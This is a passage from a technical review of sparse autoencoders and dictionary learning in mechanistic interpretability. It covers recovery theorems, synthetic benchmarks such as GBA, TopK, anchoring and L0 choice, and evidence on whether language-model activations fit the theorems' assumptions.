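The most important difference is the output scale. In a real SAE, once one unit has learned an atom, the reconstruction includes that atom, which removes it from the remaining error. Training then pushes other units only weakly towards the same atom, so they can learn different ones. Chen and colleagues say this is why their experiments needed far fewer units than the theorem requires. For m = 384, n = 100, k = 3 and q = 0.01, the formula m · q^(−k) gives 384 million units, whereas the experiments used at most about 3m, or 1,152. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why networks of practical width work. At k = 3 it requires about m³ units, so 66,000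 units would be enough for only about 40 atoms.

### Neuron resonance and other synthetic tests

Chen and colleagues tested how a unit's activation frequency affects what it learns. They generated data with three atoms per sample, held all units near a common frequency q, and varied q and the dimension n. They counted an atom as recovered if some unit's angle to it was less than a third of the smallest angle between any two atoms. Recovery succeeded only when q was in a band around the atoms' frequency θ, an effect they call neuron resonance.

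For large k, the theorem's limits on q are approximately

θ ≲ q ≲ min(√θ, nθ).

With m = 65,536 and k = 3, θ is about 0.00005. When n is well above √m, a unit can be active up to about 150 times as often as its atom appears. At n = 16, the limit is 16 times. In the experiments, the band was likewise wide for m = 128 and narrow for m = 65,536 in low dimensions. The experiments used random atoms of equal length instead of the theorem's Gaussian atoms. Some settings outside the predicted band also worked, which is consistent with the theorem because its conditions are only sufficient.

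Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the band starts to narrow only when m exceeds about n², which is 17 million atoms for n = 4,096. A dictionary with 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions still has the wide band. Chen and colleagues nevertheless expect language models to be in the narrow regime, because the models represent many more features than they have dimensions.

Other tests varied one condition at a time:

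- The number of units needed for recovery grew exponentially with k, as the theorem predicts, though from a much lower starting point.
- The 2025 version reports that recovery fell sharply when the share of an atom's samples that also contained some other atom approached 1/√m. With m = 256, that is about 6%.
- When half of the atoms were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest, GBA with four groups recovered many more atoms than a single group did. Grouping gave no clear advantage when the atoms differed in the size of their coefficients instead.

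Another test compared GBA with TopK SAEs on data where half of the samples contained 3 atoms and half contained 20. The data had 128 atoms in 42 dimensions, and the autoencoders had 8,192 units. The table shows the share of atoms that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with at least one unit.

| Method | Atoms recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, 20 active units | 98.4% |
| TopK, 30 active units | 24.2% |
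| TopK, 50 active units | 23.4% |
| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% |
| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% |

TopK did well when its setting matched the denser samples and badly when it was too high. The test did not include settings below 20, although the average sample contains 11.5 atoms. GBA did even worse when its target frequencies did not cover the atoms' actual frequency of 9%. Still, a wide range of frequencies that includes the right value is easier to choose than one exact number of active units, which supports the claim that GBA needs little tuning.

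### Tests on language models

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 units on the 1,536-dimensional outputs of layers 2, 13 and 26 of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each SAE on about 100 million tokens of either GitHub code or Wikipedia text. At equal sparsity, GBA reconstructed the outputs about as well as TopK, and better than either an SAE with an ℓ1 penalty or a single-group version of GBA.

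They also compared GBA with six other kinds of SAE on Gemma2-2B, using a standard set of interpretability benchmarks. With about 300 to 470 active units per input, GBA was best on four of nine measures. It had the highest explained variance (0.90, against 0.86 for TopK) and the lowest rate of absorption, a fault in which a unit for a general feature stays inactive because a more specific unit has taken over its role. But GBA cannot easily produce very sparse codes. At its sparsest setting, with 133 active units per input, more than a quarter of all units were never active, and GBA had the worst score on a test of removing spurious correlations.

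None of these measures tests recovery. Agreement between training runs comes closer but is still an imperfect substitute. On layer 26 with GitHub data, Chen and colleagues trained each kind of SAE from six random seeds and measured the share of units in one run that matched a unit in another with cosine similarity above 0.9. The share was 0.37% for GBA and 0.32% for TopK, or about 240 and 210 units out of 66,000. The difference was consistent across pairs of runs but small. Nearly all the matched units were among the 10% of units with the strongest peak activations.

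SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were more consistent than both by most of the criteria tested. GBA was more consistent than they were only among the 30 or so units with the highest peak activations.

The theorem does not cover surplus units, so it does not predict that most units will agree between runs. However, if two runs both recover an atom with cosine similarity of at least 0.98, their units for that atom must have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with each other. Two typical GBA runs can therefore have both recovered at most about 240 atoms this accurately, in a space of 1,536 dimensions.

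## How standard sparse autoencoder training does on data with a known dictionary

Most SAEs are trained as ReLU networks with an ℓ1 penalty or with a method from the TopK family, not with GBA. No recovery theorem covers either approach from a random start, but researchers can run them on synthetic data and compare the result with the dictionary they planted. An SAE can fail this test because its decoder columns settle on directions that are not atoms, or because its encoder computes the wrong codes even though the decoder is right.

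### What one matrix and a threshold cannot compute

An SAE encoder is amortised, meaning that one learned function computes the codes for all samples. The amortisation gap is the difference between these codes and the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard encoder is not expressive enough when the dictionary is overcomplete and samples may use two or more atoms.

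The proof compares ranks. Let W = W_enc A, an m × m matrix whose entry wᵢⱼ is the effect of atom j's coefficient on unit i. Suppose a sample contains atoms i and j with positive coefficients. ReLU passes positive values through unchanged, so unit i is correct only if

wᵢᵢxᵢ + wᵢⱼxⱼ = xᵢ.

For this to hold at all positive values, wᵢᵢ must be 1 and wᵢⱼ must be 0. Repeating the argument for every pair shows that W is the identity matrix, which has rank m. But W is the product of an m × n and an n × m matrix, so its rank is at most n. Adding a bias does not remove this contradiction. Neither does replacing ReLU with TopK or JumpReLU, which also pass active values through unchanged.

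This rules out recovering exact values on every possible code, but not finding the right support on most random codes. Arora and colleagues, and later Nguyen and colleagues, proved that similar encoders near the true dictionary can do the latter. O'Neill and colleagues make the same distinction.

The rank argument also gives a minimum size for the errors. If the diagonal of W is all ones and its rank is n, its squared entries must add up to at least m²/n. When the coefficients have mean zero and typical size 1, the typical error in an active value is then at least

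√((k − 1)(m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

This is only 0.03 for n = 4,096, m = 65,536 and k = 5, and it rises to 0.12 at k = 64. It is 0.37 in the small problem that O'Neill and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

### Measuring the gap

That problem has 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three atoms per sample and Gaussian coefficients. The score is the average absolute correlation between each true coefficient and the unit matched to it, and a similar score compares the atoms. O'Neill and colleagues separated the two halves of the task:

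- With the true codes as training targets, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder.
- With the true dictionary fixed, such networks scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. Optimising each sample's code separately, starting from the SAE's answer, did best of all.
- With neither given, and 1,024 training samples, sparse coding by gradient descent produced codes that scored over 10% higher than the SAE's. Its dictionary was also about 10% better.

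A classical method that alternates between an exact lasso solver and dictionary updates was also tested on data generated in the same way. It recovered both codes and atoms clearly better than the SAE, the larger network and the paper's own gradient-based sparse coding.

Part of the SAE's deficit may come from its ReLU rather than from amortisation. The coefficients, as described, take both signs, but a ReLU unit cannot return negative values. Even a unit that returned every positive coefficient exactly would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its target. The larger network also ends in a ReLU, so comparing the SAE with it is fairer. In a bigger version of the experiment, with n = 200, m = 1,000 and k = 20, that network's advantage over the SAE was slightly greater.

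*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026) concludes that perfect reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee correct codes. Its upper bound on the error depends on coherence and sparsity, and its lower bound comes from instability when codes pass through the decoder and encoder. The paper also proposes a training penalty that makes the codes more self-consistent, and this penalty improved code recovery on synthetic data.

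### When the true dictionary is not the optimum

Learning the wrong directions is the more serious failure, because a better encoder cannot correct them afterwards. One possible cause is that a different dictionary has a lower training loss than the true one.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a closed-form solution for SAEs and found that it generally misses the true features unless they are extremely sparse. According to Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Cui and colleagues' recovery result also requires that no two features have a positive inner product. This is a severe restriction, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy it, or 8,192 atoms when n = 4,096. In a random dictionary, about half of all pairs violate it. Cui and colleagues propose a weighted SAE, which changes the weights in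 training to favour reconstruction of the underlying features over the observed mixtures, and they report better results across several settings.

Dependence between atoms can also move the optimum. Suppose atoms a and b are perpendicular, and b appears only in samples that also contain a. If all coefficients are 1, the true code has ℓ1 norm 1 for a alone and 2 for the pair. Replacing b in the dictionary with (a + b)/√2 lowers the pair's norm to √2 and leaves reconstruction equally good, so the wrong atom gives a lower ℓ1 objective. Dorrell proved more generally that at an optimum of the ℓ1 objective, no feature is active only when another one is. Independent sparse features met his optimality condition at any angle to each other, and in small training runs features were stable only when they met it.

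### Spurious minima

Even when the truth is optimal, training may stop elsewhere. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a simplified loss in which each atom appears alone:

Σ cⱼ ‖aⱼ − W_dec σ(W_enc aⱼ)‖².

The weight cⱼ is the probability that only atom j is active, times the mean square of its coefficient.

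The reconstruction loss can be zero even if the network recovers no atoms. For example, a ReLU network with 2n units, one for each direction along each coordinate axis, reproduces every vector in n dimensions exactly. Only a sparsity requirement rules out this solution.

Training can also get stuck at points with positive loss. In one example, the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with weight 1. Unit 1 has encoder (1, 1) and decoder (½, ½), and unit 2 is dead (never active). The network reconstructs both atoms as (½, ½), for a total loss of 1. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder of unit 1 cannot lower the loss, so this point is a partial minimum. Unit 2 could lower the loss, but it receives no gradient.

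Tang and colleagues claim too broadly that such minima exist for every achievable way of dividing the atoms among units in which some unit responds to several atoms. If the weights in the two-atom example are 2 and 1, alternately optimising the encoder and decoder of unit 1 doubles the ratio between its two decoder entries in each round. The unit therefore turns towards the heavier atom and recovers it, and no partial minimum remains in which it responds to both. The printed proof replaces a vector with a scalar when computing the encoder's gradient. The other atom still goes unrecovered while unit 2 is dead, so the example still supports the common practice of restarting dead units.

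The simplified loss is also a poor approximation at realistic densities. Tang and colleagues bound the probability that two or more atoms appear together by θ², but this probability grows with the number of atoms. With 1,000 independent atoms and θ = 0.01, only about one sample in 2,000 contains fewer than two atoms.

### A benchmark with 1,000 atoms

By default, the benchmark uses 100,000 samples in n = 768 dimensions, with nonnegative, independent coefficients and an average k of 10. An optimisation procedure spreads the atoms until no inner product between two of them exceeds 0.1. The SAEs have 16,000 units, and an atom counts as recovered if its inner product with some encoder direction exceeds a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. These thresholds correspond to column-wise errors of 0.45 and 0.32.

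The proposed improvement, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some encoder and decoder directions towards atoms the researcher already knows, in this case 100 of the 1,000.

| SAE | Active units per sample | Atoms recovered | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2,787 | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 1,572 | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 54 | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 65 | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 59 | 83.7% | 87.3% |

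BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch, so the number of active units can vary between samples. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, and each one must reconstruct the data by itself.

The two zeros are weak evidence about ReLU or JumpReLU themselves. With more than 1,500 active units in 768 dimensions, the codes are not sparse, and many dictionaries fit the data equally well. A fair test would have used a stronger sparsity penalty.

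The gains from anchoring are modest, and the score includes the atoms that the researcher supplied. If all 100 supplied atoms count as recovered, the improvement on the other 900 is between 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points. Anchoring helped far more in one variant with θ = 0.005, where it raised JumpReLU's recovery from 12% to 75%. One ablation lists 85.5% recovery for an anchored ReLU SAE, on what looks like the same data as the 0% above. This must be an error, because the average best inner product reported with it is 0.29, and 85.5% recovery would require an average of at least 0.77.

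For TopK, tuning the number of active units helped more than anchoring. Without anchors, TopK recovered 86.7% of the atoms with 128 active units, 93.9% with 64 and 100% with 32. The number of active units probably also explains the odd result that TopK recovered more atoms from denser data, 98.8% with k = 100 atoms per sample against 82.2% with k = 5. A number far too high for five atoms per sample may be about right for 100.

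TopK recovered 84 to 85% whether the limit on inner products between atoms was 0.05, 0.2 or 0.5, but the test does not show how well TopK recovers strongly overlapping atoms. The procedure for constructing the dictionaries stops once it meets the limit, and 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions already have a coherence of about 0.19, so the dictionaries labelled 0.2 and 0.5 were probably much alike.

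### The wrong number of active units

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the effect of L0 directly. Their main test used 50 perpendicular atoms in 100 dimensions, with correlated supports and an average of 11 atoms per sample. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million samples. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned every atom. With L0 set to 18, it learned many atoms correctly but mixed others, and with L0 set to 5, every unit was a mixture of atoms.

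When L0 is too low, mixing atoms within a unit reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose two perpendicular atoms each appear alone in 20% of samples and together in another 20%, always with coefficient 1, and the SAE may use one unit per sample. If each unit points exactly along its atom, the average squared error is 0.2, all of it from samples that contain both atoms. Rotating one unit 32° towards the other atom lowers the error to 0.076. In the larger test at L0 = 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true atoms had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved for a two-atom model that the true dictionary is not a local minimum when L0 is too low, so starting training there would not help. They confirmed this with five atoms in 20 dimensions, where an SAE initialized at the true dictionary drifted away from it when trained with L0 at 1.8 instead of the correct 2.

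Units mixed in a positive component of atoms that tended to appear with their own atom and a negative component of atoms that tended not to. In the five-atom test, no mixing occurred at L0 = 1.8 when the atoms were uncorrelated.

Training also corrects an L0 that starts too high more easily than one that starts too low. The SAE still found the correct atoms when L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many units remained wrong when it rose from 2 to 11. A researcher who does not know k is therefore safer starting high, although too high a final value also hurts, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test of TopK.

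To choose L0 without knowing the atoms, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several values and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns. Units that mix atoms overlap more, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0. This held in their main test and roughly held in their only large test with an overcomplete dictionary, which had 50 atoms in 40 dimensions. For the overcomplete test, they report the similarity measure but not how many atoms the SAEs recovered.

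### Coherent atoms and dead units

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, connect the two failures. When atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in a sample can move the best ℓ1 code from one atom to another. A single matrix with moderate weights cannot reproduce these jumps. They argue that training instead pushes the affected units below the ReLU threshold, where they get no gradient and die.

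The synthetic data have n = 256, m = 1,024 and k = 16. Each atom combines its own random direction with a direction shared by all atoms. Without the shared part, the coherence is about 0.33, and every type of SAE worked reasonably well. With a strong shared part, any two atoms have an inner product of about 0.9, and 97.7% of TopK units died at L0 = 16. If the SAE had one unit per atom, only about 24 units were left, so it could have recovered at most 2.3% of the atoms.

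Chaudhry and colleagues propose adding a squared penalty on the code and adjusting each unit's ℓ1 penalty according to its past activity. These changes reduced the share of dead units to 41%. They also prove that the optimal code then changes by at most 1/√(8λ) times the change in the sample, where λ is the strength of the squared penalty. Their theorem on selecting the right features assumes a known dictionary, so it does not guarantee that training recovers the dictionary.

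The comparison somewhat disadvantages TopK, because all models were trained without the usual methods for reviving dead units. The data are also less difficult than a coherence of 0.9 suggests. The shared direction dominates the variance, so a learner can find it as the leading principal component and project it out. The remaining problem is close to the low-coherence problem in 255 dimensions, although any noise is then about three times as large relative to the signal. A simple preprocessing step like those in the complete-dictionary algorithms might therefore have prevented much of the failure.

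### Comparison with the proved regimes

The table shows where these tests lie relative to the coherence condition for basis pursuit, (2k − 1) × coherence < 1.

| Test | n | m | k | Coherence | Largest k the condition allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 3 | at least 0.26 | 2 | SAE atoms about 10% worse than sparse coding |
| Tang and colleagues, TopK set to 32 | 768 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1, positive overlaps only | 5 | 100% recovered |
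| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, L0 = 11 | 100 | 50 | 11 | 0 | any | 100% recovered |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, L0 = 5 | 100 | 50 | 11 | 0 | any | every unit mixed |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, no shared part | 256 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.33 | 2 | few dead units, recovery not reported |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, shared part | 256 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.9 | 1 | at most 2.3% recovered by TopK |

The best result is well beyond what any theorem covers. On the 1,000-atom benchmark, TopK found every atom with k = 10, while the sparsity limit of Arora and colleagues, √n/(μ log n), is about 1.5 if the constant is one. However, TopK used 16 units per atom, and the score doesn't measure what the surplus units learned.

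The failure at L0 = 5 occurred on a much easier dictionary. Subgradient descent provably recovers orthogonal dictionaries with up to half of the atoms active and doesn't require choosing an L0, but the proof assumes independent coefficients. Nobody has run it on these data, whose coefficients are correlated, or run clustering or SPORADIC on any of these benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the algorithms with guarantees would do better.

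## Whether language-model activations meet the assumptions

The sparsity, coherence and coefficient distribution are unknown in a language model, whereas the experimenter sets them in a synthetic benchmark. Researchers can measure them only on dictionaries that an SAE has learned. These measurements describe the model's own atoms only if the SAE has found them, which is uncertain.

### The theorems at language-model size

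A typical SAE might have n = 4,096, m = 65,536 and k = 64. The table shows the main theorems applied to a random dictionary of this size, with unspecified constants set to one. Such a dictionary has a coherence of about 0.10.

| Result | Condition | At this size |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, A known | (2k − 1) × coherence < 1 | k at most 5 |
| Arora and colleagues, clustering and simple update rule | k ≤ √n/(μ log n) | k at most 1.15 |
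| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating minimization | printed constants | n above 2.5 billion, even for k = 1 |
| Novikov and White | k ≤ n/log⁶ n | k at most 0.01 |
| Qu and colleagues | m/n below 3 | m/n is 16 |
| Barak and colleagues, for an error of 0.32 | τ below 10⁻¹¹⁶ | τ is about 0.001 |
| Chen and colleagues | m^((k+3)/2) units | about 10¹⁶¹ units |

No theorem covers language-model activations, and most rely on assumptions that are far from being met. But these limits come from the proofs, not from observed failures. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted random dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 atoms per sample. For the largest dictionary, the coherence condition allows only two atoms per sample, even if the dictionary is known.

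Their method, ConSDL, is close to the alternating minimization that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. It finds each sample's code by ℓ1 minimization, refits the selected coefficients without the ℓ1 penalty, and then updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty on similar atoms that are active together. With a million samples, it recovered atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where a few atoms were far more common than the rest. When atoms were equally common, the average cosine similarity between the atoms TopK SAEs learned and the true atoms was 0.98 for the smallest dictionary but 0.18 for the largest, where random directions would score about 0.14.

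So the table does not settle whether recovery is possible at this size. It matters more whether activations have the structure the theorems assume.

### Sparsity

Researchers usually choose an SAE's L0, so it does not show how many atoms the language model uses in each activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used L0 values from 80 to 320 for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. All of these values exceed √n, which is 48. If the true k is similar, the data are too dense for clustering even with ideal constants.

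Reconstruction error cannot identify the right L0, because in a TopK SAE it keeps falling as L0 rises. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test instead uses the similarity between decoder columns, which should be lowest near the correct L0. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports cosine similarities among 22 directions in Gemini text embeddings that detect words starting with "a" or with particular two-letter prefixes. The median was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 units and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active units (128 instead of 64), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

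In the same paper, the general feature for words starting with "a" first became less accurate as the SAEs grew wider, then recovered. The dip disappeared when SAEs of every width used 128 active units, so an L0 of 32 or 64 was probably too low for these embeddings.

### Incoherence and restricted isometry

Learned dictionaries often violate incoherence. A nonnegative code needs two opposed elements, d and −d, to represent a direction that takes both signs, and Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain such pairs. A single exact pair raises the coherence to 1, so the classical condition fails even for k = 1.

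Averages can hide this problem. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) defines mean self-coherence as the average squared inner product between different atoms. For a random dictionary of 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the average is about 0.00024. If all the atoms came in exactly opposed pairs, it would be only 6% higher.

Overlap may matter less between atoms that never appear together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that a dictionary can contain closely aligned atoms as long as no input activates both. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured cumulative overlap among atoms in vision-model SAEs and found that it differed between atoms active together and the dictionary as a whole. But two nearly parallel atoms can still fit the same input similarly well, even if the encoder never activates both.

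Nelson and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a counterexample based on this kind of competition. Their dictionary includes two perpendicular atoms, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two others in the same plane, such as (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two, so two encoders can reconstruct it equally well with no active atom in common. The proof makes the same substitution for every input. To do this, it allows negative codes, which are needed to write a vector like (1, 0) using the second pair, and it puts all the atoms in a subspace of k dimensions. The theorem therefore does not establish that trained SAEs have this problem.

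To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues use an approximate RIP, which must hold only for sets S that combine the supports of two actual samples. Opposed atoms still violate it if one sample uses d and another uses −d. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy approximate RIP, reconstruct almost every input with error at most ε, and have sufficiently varied supports and coefficients, then their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that tends to zero as ε does. While formalizing the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, and strengthened it.

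Approximate RIP is easier to test than RIP. The measurement is

R = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of W_SᵀW_S, and W_S contains the decoder columns in S. Perpendicular atoms give R = 0. With k = 40, S contains 80 atoms, and for random atoms in 768 dimensions R is about 0.10. On activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, it was 0.183 for a standard TopK SAE and 0.114 for one trained with a penalty on R.

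The second value is close to that of a random dictionary, but neither value is enough to conclude that approximate RIP holds with a small constant, because the constant δ depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1, while R is an average. For 80 random atoms, the eigenvalues run from about 0.46 to 1.75, so δ is already around 0.75, and SPORADIC's theorem requires it to be less than 0.125. R = 0.183 is also compatible with an eigenvalue of zero, in which case some codes would not be unique.

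Nelson and colleagues also measured how well independent runs on Pythia-160M agreed with each other. In the table, AbsTopK keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes, including negative ones. iSAE adds the penalty on R, and iSAE-ME also computes the code in five steps. The last column converts the reported overlap between supports into a number of atoms.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | R | Average similarity of matched atoms | Active atoms in common, out of 40 |
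|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | about 23 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | about 31 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | about 28 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | about 22 |

Allowing negative codes accounts for all of the improvement in stability. The penalty on R made the dictionary better conditioned but slightly reduced agreement. The multi-step encoder reconstructed the activations best but had the lowest agreement. On synthetic data with random atoms, the same design had been almost perfectly stable, with an average similarity of 0.999. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimization problem. Another possibility is that the activations lack a unique sparse code, which the synthetic data had by construction.

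### Signs, co-occurrence and frequency

Most theorems for overcomplete dictionaries require coefficients that average to zero, and many rely on random signs. Nonnegative features violate both assumptions. Barak and colleagues subtract one sample from another, which makes each coefficient symmetric around zero but increases the number of active atoms from 64 to about 128.

However, the signs are not independent. If the first sample contains both "Music" and "Jazz" and the second contains neither, both coefficients in the difference are positive, and if the samples are swapped, both are negative. If the two codes are x and x′, the covariance of x − x′ is twice that of x, so every correlation stays the same. For two equally rare features with coefficients of 1, each present in half of the samples that contain the other, the correlation is about 0.5 before and after subtraction. So proofs that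 use independent random signs to cancel the unwanted terms still don't apply.

Many features of language depend on one another. In the Gemini SAE with 131,072 units, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* identified 114,762 parent-child pairs, which form chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. A child feature that appears only with its parent violates every limit on co-occurrence in the recovery theorems.

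Hierarchy also makes the child's direction ambiguous. If b appears only with a, then for any λ ≥ 0

xₐa + x_b b = (xₐ + λx_b)a + x_b(b − λa).

The right-hand side is just as sparse, its coefficients are still nonnegative, and each is active on the same samples as before. So the paper's theorem for hierarchical data guarantees recovery of which samples each feature is active on, but not of the feature's direction.

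By contrast, Dorrell found no violations of his optimality condition among pairs of about 3,700 sufficiently active features in an SAE trained with an ℓ1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The condition rules out any feature that appears only with another. Some pairs did violate it when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these violations tended to be hierarchical. For example, one grammatical feature was active on French text only when a feature for French loan words was.

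The two SAEs come from different models, but the difference in their training objectives alone could produce the contrast. An ℓ1 penalty favors merging a child with its parent, while TopK training does not if enough units can be active. The number of hierarchies in a learned dictionary therefore depends partly on how the researcher trained it, and is weak evidence of how many exist among the model's own atoms.

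Unequal feature frequencies also violate the assumption in most of the theorems that all atoms are about equally common. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 units on Pythia-160M, and its features ranged from 0.1 to about 592,000 activations per million tokens. Ruetz and Schnass's theorem allows unequal frequencies, but the number of samples it requires grows with the inverse cube of the rarest atom's frequency. If the rarest atom appears 2.4 times per million tokens, the theorem requires about 7 × 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants.

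### Dense features and unexplained error

Some learned features are not sparse. Dorrell discusses earlier work that found SAE features in Gemma 2 active on 10 to 50% of inputs. These features came in opposed pairs, which disappeared when the code could be negative. Dorrell solved the single-variable case exactly and showed that, when the ℓ1 penalty is weak, the optimal code uses one unit if the variable is active less than half the time and two opposed units if it is active more often. An opposed pair may therefore represent one dense, signed quantity that the SAE has split between two units.

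Dense features may be few. In the SAE trained by Song and colleagues, only 33 features were active on more than 2.7% of tokens. A learner could perhaps estimate the dense directions separately and remove them, but the recovery theorems do not cover data that mix dense and sparse parts.

SAEs also don't fit the data exactly. The fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues explained about 85% of the variance. If 64 atoms with coefficients of 1 explain 85%, the remaining 15% has as much energy as 11 more atoms. Independent noise of that size, spread evenly over all dimensions, would do little harm, because it would raise the unwanted part of the inner product between two samples by about 18%. If the remainder instead consists of atoms that the SAE missed, the true k is larger and the dictionary is incomplete.

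Dorrell showed that an optimal ℓ1 dictionary can leave real features in the error. This can happen when the missing feature varies widely while each learned feature is inactive. An SAE with a "dog" feature can't leave "labrador" entirely unexplained, because labradors appear only when "dog" is active. The objective then pushes some of the labrador direction into the dog atom. Both outcomes violate the assumption of independent noise, and the second also corrupts a learned atom.

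### The number of atoms and samples

Nobody knows how many atoms a language model has, if it has any. Song and colleagues used synthetic data with eight atoms per sample to test the effect of a wrong guess. With 160 units for 80 true atoms, the average similarity between true atoms and their matched units was 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Several units could represent the same atom about equally well, and different runs used different ones. When an SAE has surplus units, disagreement between runs can therefore exaggerate its failure to recover the atoms. With 80 units for 800 atoms, the two similarities fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

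Sample size is the assumption that practice comes closest to meeting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, at m = 65,536 and k = 64 the simple update rule of Arora and colleagues needs about 4 million samples per round, and their clustering algorithm about 270 million in total. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, and Nelson and colleagues on 512 million. But neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the number of useful samples is far smaller for rare atoms.

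### Agreement between training runs

If training reliably recovered the same true dictionary, SAEs trained from different random seeds would learn nearly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They matched the units of two runs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same unit and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

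Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 units on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a given run still had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these units had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The unit matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

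The overlap shrank as the SAEs became wider or had more active units, and grew with longer training. It was larger for SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

Song and colleagues report a more optimistic result, an agreement of 0.80 for TopK on Pythia-160M. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 0.80 is an average cosine similarity over all matched pairs, not a share of features above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used an SAE half as wide, trained it on a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Average similarity rose with feature frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The rarest units usually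 had no counterpart, but many other unmatched units were active more often than those that matched in every run.

Agreement seems to be informative about recovery. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, the two had a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Across two vision and two language models, ConSDL improved agreement by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for codes over the average of six kinds of SAE. These results are encouraging for per-sample decoding, but the correlation was measured on data that had a true dictionary. If a model's activations have no true dictionary, agreement may only reflect an algorithm's consistent biases.

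### Random directions and untrained networks

Good scores on standard evaluations are even weaker evidence. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. One control froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder, and a third let each decoder column move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

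| Measure | Controls | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing model behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third control is less random than it sounds, because training can still change a column substantially. A column can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to it. The SAEs also had 73,728 units in 2,304 dimensions, which leaves many ways to build an activation from imperfect atoms. The experiment shows that these scores can't prove recovery, but it doesn't show that the fully trained directions are wrong.

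*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. Some features of the trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but the average scores often didn't show this.

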